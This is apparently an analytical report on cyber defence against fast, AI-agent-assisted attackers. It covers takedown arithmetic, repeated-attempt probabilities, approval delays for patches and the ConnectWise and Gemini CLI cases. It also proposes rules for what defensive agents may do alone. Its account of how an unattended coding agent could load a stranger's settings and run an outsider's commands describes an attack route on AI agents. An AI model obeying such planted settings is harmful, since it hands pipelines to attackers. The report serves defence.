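Halving the time to takedown reduces the share of time the slow attacker is online by 17 percentage points, but reduces the fastest attacker's share by only 0.2 points. Before that improvement, ten takedowns over 30 days keep the slow attacker offline for 240 hours. Over the same period, defenders would carry out about 15 takedowns against the fastest attacker, who rebuilds in six minutes, and keep it offline for 90 minutes. Halving the time to takedown would mean about 30 takedowns for three hours offline. To reduce this attacker's time online to the slow attacker's 67 per cent, defenders would have to remove every server within 12 minutes.

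The six-minute figure underestimates real rebuild time, which starts when the attacker loses the server and includes the time he takes to notice. A lone criminal who loses his server just as he goes to sleep for eight hours will be online for 86 per cent of that cycle, however quickly his agent works in the morning. An agent that watched the server and replaced it unprompted would remove this delay, but in Trend Micro's logs a person still had to start the move and shut down the old server.

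Rebuild time also depends on the lost item that takes longest to replace. If a new server takes six minutes but the infected computers cannot find it, the attacker may have to infect them again. If that takes a week, the share of time online falls to 48/(48 + 168), or 22 per cent. Defenders should therefore remove the parts that are hardest to replace, and remove them together. Trend Micro recommends combining any server removal with network-level blocking and watching for machines that try to reconnect.

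The formula treats an attacker as either fully online or fully offline, but Tycoon2FA kept about a quarter of its activity going on its worst days. The formula also counts every hour equally, although even a short interruption could matter to a company that uses the time to find and fix a flaw its approval process missed.

### What takedowns still achieve

Takedowns can help the police find and arrest the people behind an attack, and attackers can't replace an arrested operator by setting up a new server. In May 2026 the authorities arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf, and they later extradited him to the United States. CrowdStrike found no reports of action against individuals in the Tycoon2FA case. It says that disruption is harder to sustain when police can't combine it with arrests or seizures of physical assets. The two cases fit this view, since Tycoon2FA returned and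 there is no clear evidence that Kimwolf did. Two cases aren't enough to settle the matter, though, and Lumen had also been putting pressure on Kimwolf for months.

Investigators also gain information. Computer Weekly's *Tycoon2FA phishing platform dismantled in major operation* reports that the operation identified the service's ringleaders and some of its criminal users. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks malicious activity online, says in *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* that it sent national response teams a list of domains its partners had linked to the service. The list is of limited use for blocking future attacks, because the operators can abandon those domains. But organisations can use it to search old records for employees who visited the pages, then cancel stolen sessions and passwords that still work.

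A takedown can also drive customers away from a criminal service. CrowdStrike thinks the takedown of Tycoon2FA probably interrupted its users' campaigns and damaged its long-term reputation, even though activity recovered. Subscribers pay for reliability, and those who learn that police have studied the service may worry about being identified. The criminal in Trend Micro's logs ran his botnet only for himself, so he had no customers to lose.

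The customers may go to a competitor. When investigators disrupted Lumma, another password-stealing service, Lumen saw Rhadamanthys grow to take its place. After police disrupted Rhadamanthys, activity by two more rivals increased. Botnets similarly compete for infected devices. A Lumen researcher told CyberScoop that the seizure of a botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, and the arrest of its alleged leader, had cleared the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf. Police had removed the people and servers that controlled the devices, but many devices were still open to infection, and Aisuru took over what remained.

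## How fast rebuilding by attackers interacts with weaker approval

An attacker who replaces a lost server within hours can soon try again, and an organisation that has stopped checking its agents' changes may leave more flaws for the attacker to find. Each problem seems likely to make the other worse, but none of the sources used here measures this effect. The argument therefore relies on findings that researchers have documented separately, some of which are much better supported than others.

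### More attempts

Suppose thieves keep trying to get harmful changes into the online shop's software, and each attempt has a probability q of passing every check. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The table shows the result for two illustrative values of q, 2 per cent without human approval and 1 per cent with it.

| Attempts | Without approval (q = 2%) | With approval (q = 1%) |
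|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

Approval helps a lot if the number of attempts stays the same. But an attacker who responds by making 100 attempts instead of 50 does almost as well as he would without approval.

Halving q is also optimistic for an ordinary review, because it assumes that reviewers stop half of the harmful changes that get past the automated checks. Braz and colleagues measured about that rate in reviewers who were instructed to look for security problems, but only 12 per cent in reviewers who were not. At 12 per cent, q would fall only to 1.76 per cent, and the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds would still be 59 per cent.

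The number of extra attempts an attacker gains by rebuilding quickly depends on the defenders. If every attempt eventually costs him his server, the number he can make in 30 days is about

720 / (hours until he loses the server + hours to rebuild it).

Cutting an attacker's rebuild time from 24 hours to six minutes raises the number of attempts from 10 to 15 when defenders take 48 hours to remove a server, and from about 29 to about 650 when they take one hour. Fast rebuilding helps attackers most against defenders who remove servers quickly, because it cancels much of the benefit of that speed.

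### When attempts are not independent

An attacker who sets up a new server may use it to repeat the same attack. Suppose the 2 per cent means that one method in fifty works against the shop. An attacker who tries a single method fifty times has only a 2 per cent chance of success. One who tries five unrelated methods ten times each has a chance of about 10 per cent, far below the 64 per cent in the table.

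Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that in October 2026, attackers whom Microsoft links to the Chinese state used automated password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. Account locks stopped almost 98 per cent of the activity, so most of the guesses had no chance of working. If each guess had had an independent one-in-10,000 chance, about 15 would have worked. The shop's login edit removed account locks for anyone who claimed to be using the phone app, and a single missed flaw like this can make repeated guessing worthwhile where it would otherwise fail.

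Attempts can also depend on one another, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, a Russian-language article published by iXBT, CrowdStrike investigated a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a block. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from a server that controls access to the network.

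Some attackers have used a variety of methods without needing an agent to improvise them. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes a group that has exploited more than 16 vulnerabilities since 2023, switching quickly between them before organisations install the patches. For the shop, the number of different methods an attacker can try probably matters more than the number of servers he can set up. One obvious attack may also make a reviewer suspicious of the next change, but many may wear her out.

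### New addresses and tampered components

Cisco Talos' *Beyond IOCs* calls the kind of indicators that blocklists contain "only the tactical layer" of what defenders can learn about an attack. If thieves use IP addresses with no bad history to guess passwords, a blocklist won't stop them, so the shop has to rely on its login check, and therefore on whoever reviewed the last change to it.

An attacker can also reach the shop through a third-party component. The FBI's July 2026 notice, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP*, describes large-scale attacks on widely used tools for developers and security teams. HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools* reports that the group put malicious code into legitimate packages. The security company Arete reports that on 21 October, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source component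 for connecting programs to AI models, through its release pipeline.

An unattended agent that keeps components up to date could install a version like that, see the tests pass and release it within minutes. A blocklist would probably not help, because the component comes from its usual source under its usual name. Human approval might not help much either if the reviewer sees only a new version number. A short wait before installing routine updates could do more, since it gives other people time to discover the tampering.

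### The Gemini CLI flaw

Agents can also pick up harmful instructions or settings from the material they work on. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (24 April 2026) describes two such weaknesses in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and gives them the maximum severity score of 10. Both affected agents running unattended, as in automated pipelines. One made the agent trust the settings in whatever folder it was working on, even if the folder came from a stranger's pull request. The other made the agent ignore the user's detailed limits on which commands it could run when it was in a mode that runs commands without asking. Under certain conditions, either weakness could have let an outsider run commands in the pipeline.

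Missing sign-off contributed directly to the first weakness. In interactive use, the user had to explicitly trust a folder before the agent would load its settings, but the unattended mode skipped that step. With the second weakness, the user had knowingly given up approval of each command but could reasonably have expected the limits to remain. Requiring approval before a merge would not have helped with a stranger's pull request, because the agent could run the harmful commands while reviewing it.

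Researchers at two security companies reported these weaknesses through Google's reward programme, and the advisory doesn't mention any attacks that used them. The case shows a route an attacker could have taken, but there is no evidence that anyone took it or that fast rebuilding was involved.

Google's fix makes the unattended mode require explicit trust as well. A team can grant that trust once for a workflow that handles only trusted people's changes, which is much less work than approving every run. Google's standard pipeline integration received the fix automatically, but teams that had pinned a version had to upgrade themselves. Automatic updates helped here, but they could also have delivered the malicious version of LiteLLM.

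### ConnectWise and the cost of a weak record

The attackers who failed to guess passwords in October had more success with a stolen credential. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup app copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, so an administrator at each customer has to give it broad permissions. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that the attackers used a credential belonging to the app to enter at least 162 customers' accounts on 15 October. This gave them the access those customers had already approved for the app.

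The FBI included the compromise in a November notice about ARTEX, a set of AI agents designed for testing an organisation's defences. According to Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*, the notice says ARTEX can cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to under three hours. It also says that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress, a security company that monitored some of the victims, describes scripted tools steered by an operator. It considers this consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove the attack.

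There is no evidence that missing sign-off let the attackers in. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that customers had approved the app but could not have exposed the credential, because ConnectWise held it. When Help Net Security reported on the case, ConnectWise had not established how the attackers obtained the credential. An unreviewed change inside ConnectWise is possible, but so are many other explanations.

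The case is better evidence that permanent approval is dangerous. Each administrator had approved the app once, perhaps years earlier, and the attackers could use that approval too. In one customer's account, another ConnectWise app made itself a global administrator, the most powerful role. Within about five minutes, it had added new credentials to two other trusted apps. The credentials would have stayed valid until 2028, so the attackers could have returned without rebuilding anything. Requiring a second person to approve new administrator roles might have stopped this step.

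ConnectWise shut off the backup app's access at 5 a.m. UTC on 17 October, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. That was nearly 47 hours after the main wave of sign-ins began, and the wave had lasted less than two and a half hours. The shutdown prevented new connections but did not undo what the attackers had already changed. Customers had to look for planted credentials and altered roles themselves, because ConnectWise could not see inside their accounts.

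Uncertainty about which changes were legitimate made this harder. Huntress saw ConnectWise apps give themselves administrator roles in about 50 organisations. The evidence suggests that ConnectWise's own automation made most of these changes, but ConnectWise had not confirmed this. A record of who had authorised each role, and why, would have helped customers separate routine changes from hostile ones. Without one, an administrator risks either removing a role that a service needs or leaving one that an attacker can use.

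A separate attack suggests how forgotten approvals can cause trouble. On 11 November, attackers installed malicious software on at least 288 computers at 48 organisations through ScreenConnect, another ConnectWise product. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, an article by a competitor, reports that Huntress linked the attack to a third-party extension that people had typically added for a project and then left in place. A second wave two days later affected 205 computers at 41 organisations. ConnectWise disabled this extension and four others wherever it could, but attacks continued on some systems that its partners ran themselves. The article doesn't establish that poor records caused the second wave, but an organisation can't quickly remove an extension if nobody remembers that it is there.

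Better identification also seems to help organisations cut off an agent. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* cites a VentureBeat survey of 89 organisations that use or test agents. Those that gave each agent its own identity were almost twice as likely to say they could revoke its access within minutes. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result makes sense because cancelling a shared credential stops every agent that uses it, including those the business needs.

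ConnectWise also shows that blocklists can remain useful against attackers with AI agents, because attackers who can replace their addresses don't always do so. These attackers kept using the same range of addresses. The address used in the main wave had tried to guess passwords at four law firms on the two previous days, so a shared warning could have made the later sign-ins suspicious.

### How much of the patching delay is approval?

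Approval slows defenders as well as careless developers. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2026 to fully fix a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier. Meanwhile, attackers can use a patch to find the vulnerability it fixes. A Google report quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) says attackers increasingly use AI to analyse patches automatically and attack systems that haven't installed them.

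The 43 days are not broken down by stage, so they don't show how long approval takes. An organisation also has to learn about the vulnerability, find every affected system, test the patch and arrange a time to install it. If patches become ready at random times and a board meets once a week, the average wait for the board is 3.5 days, or 8 per cent of the total, and abolishing the board would reduce the total to 39.5 days. If a colleague approves the patch within half a day, approval accounts for only about 1 per cent.

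The same wait matters much more to an organisation that does everything else quickly. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities. An agency that needs three days for the technical work would take an average of 6.5 days if a weekly board had to approve the fix, and would miss the deadline.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which helps organisations find and fix security flaws, had a similar delay after detecting an attack. Attackers broke into its ticketing system in September, and AI agents carried out the later steps. DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare its first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. Faster detection could have saved at most 19 minutes. The published times do not show how much of the remaining time the team spent waiting for permission.

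Whether approval of a patch is worth the wait depends on two risks. If a harmful update and an attack through the unpatched hole would do equal damage, approval reduces the overall risk when

share of updates that are harmful × share of those that approval stops > daily chance of an attack × days of waiting.

Suppose one update in 1,000 is harmful and approval stops half of these, so approval prevents harm in 0.05 per cent of updates. If an unpatched system has a 0.5 per cent chance of being attacked each day, waiting 2.4 hours for approval would add as much risk as approval removes. A half-day wait would add five times as much, and a 3.5-day wait 35 times as much.

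For an update that doesn't close a security hole, waiting adds almost no risk from attackers, so the same approval is worthwhile. These rates are invented, and an organisation with a history of tampered updates might reach a different answer. But at these rates, a single approval rule for all updates is hard to justify. Urgent patches need an approver who can answer within an hour or two, or a rule that lets the agent proceed without approval.

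### Letting defensive agents act alone

Even an hour can be too long once an attack is under way. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports that the average time attackers take to spread to other devices after a break-in has fallen to 29 minutes, according to CrowdStrike. In a decoy system run by Amazon, an AI agent completed an entire attack in 12 minutes 42 seconds. A security team that needs permission to disconnect a machine may lose several more while it waits.

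In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a GitLab executive argues that defenders should use agents to investigate attacks, contain them and propose fixes. The agents would estimate how much damage each change could do and recommend how closely people should review it, with intensive human oversight for high-risk changes. GitLab sells software for this kind of work. His proposal is more cautious than his comparison with fully autonomous attackers might suggest, but it depends on the agents recognising which changes are dangerous.

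An organisation can avoid some of that dependence by deciding beforehand what a defensive agent may do. The table gives one possible set of rules for the shop.

| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address for an hour | Some customers can't connect for an hour | Act alone, then notify a person |
| Freeze one account | One customer has to ask for access | Act alone, up to a daily limit |
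| Return to the last version a person approved | Customers temporarily lose a new feature or fix | Act alone if the newer version hasn't changed how data is stored |
| Install a supplier's urgent patch | The patch may be faulty or malicious | Start with a few systems and keep the old version |
| Write and release a new security fix | The fix may contain another flaw | Require a person's approval |
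| Delete data or expand its own permissions | The organisation may be unable to recover | Require a person's approval and enforce it technically |

Under these rules, a named person still approves the agent's powers, but does so before the emergency. The approval can limit how long an action lasts and how many customers it affects. It also identifies someone who can change the rules if the agent keeps making mistakes.

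This arrangement would have suited the shop's login edit. If an agent had detected a surge in password guesses at 2 a.m., it could have restored the previous login check. Some honest customers would have been locked out again until morning, but the thieves would have had to stop guessing. An agent with unrestricted autonomy could have written a new login check instead, but nobody would have examined it for flaws either.

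A reversible action can still do harm. When ConnectWise shut off its backup service, customers couldn't restore lost data. Eight days later, on 25 October, the company was still preparing to bring its partners back, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. The shutdown was probably right, but an agent that made the same decision on a false alarm could have done serious damage. A sensible rule should therefore consider an action's effects while it is in force as well as whether someone can undo it. Huntress told administrators to disable the affected apps without deleting them, which stopped the apps' access but allowed it to be restored later, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

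Attackers can also turn a defensive agent against its owner. They might imitate honest customers so that the agent blocks the real ones, or trigger a rollback to an older version with a known vulnerability. If they steal the agent's credential, they gain its permissions. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers added credentials to two apps, one of which belonged to Huntress, the security company. An agent that could only impose temporary blocks and switch to approved versions would be much less useful to a thief than one that could change anything.

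Automatic blocks work best when the attack is easy to recognise. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that attacks by AI agents can produce telltale bursts of activity, and a defensive agent needs little judgement to respond to 2,900 failed logins a minute. A tampered component or a two-line change to a login check produces no such burst before release. Faster responses to attacks therefore do little to replace reviewing changes that look routine.
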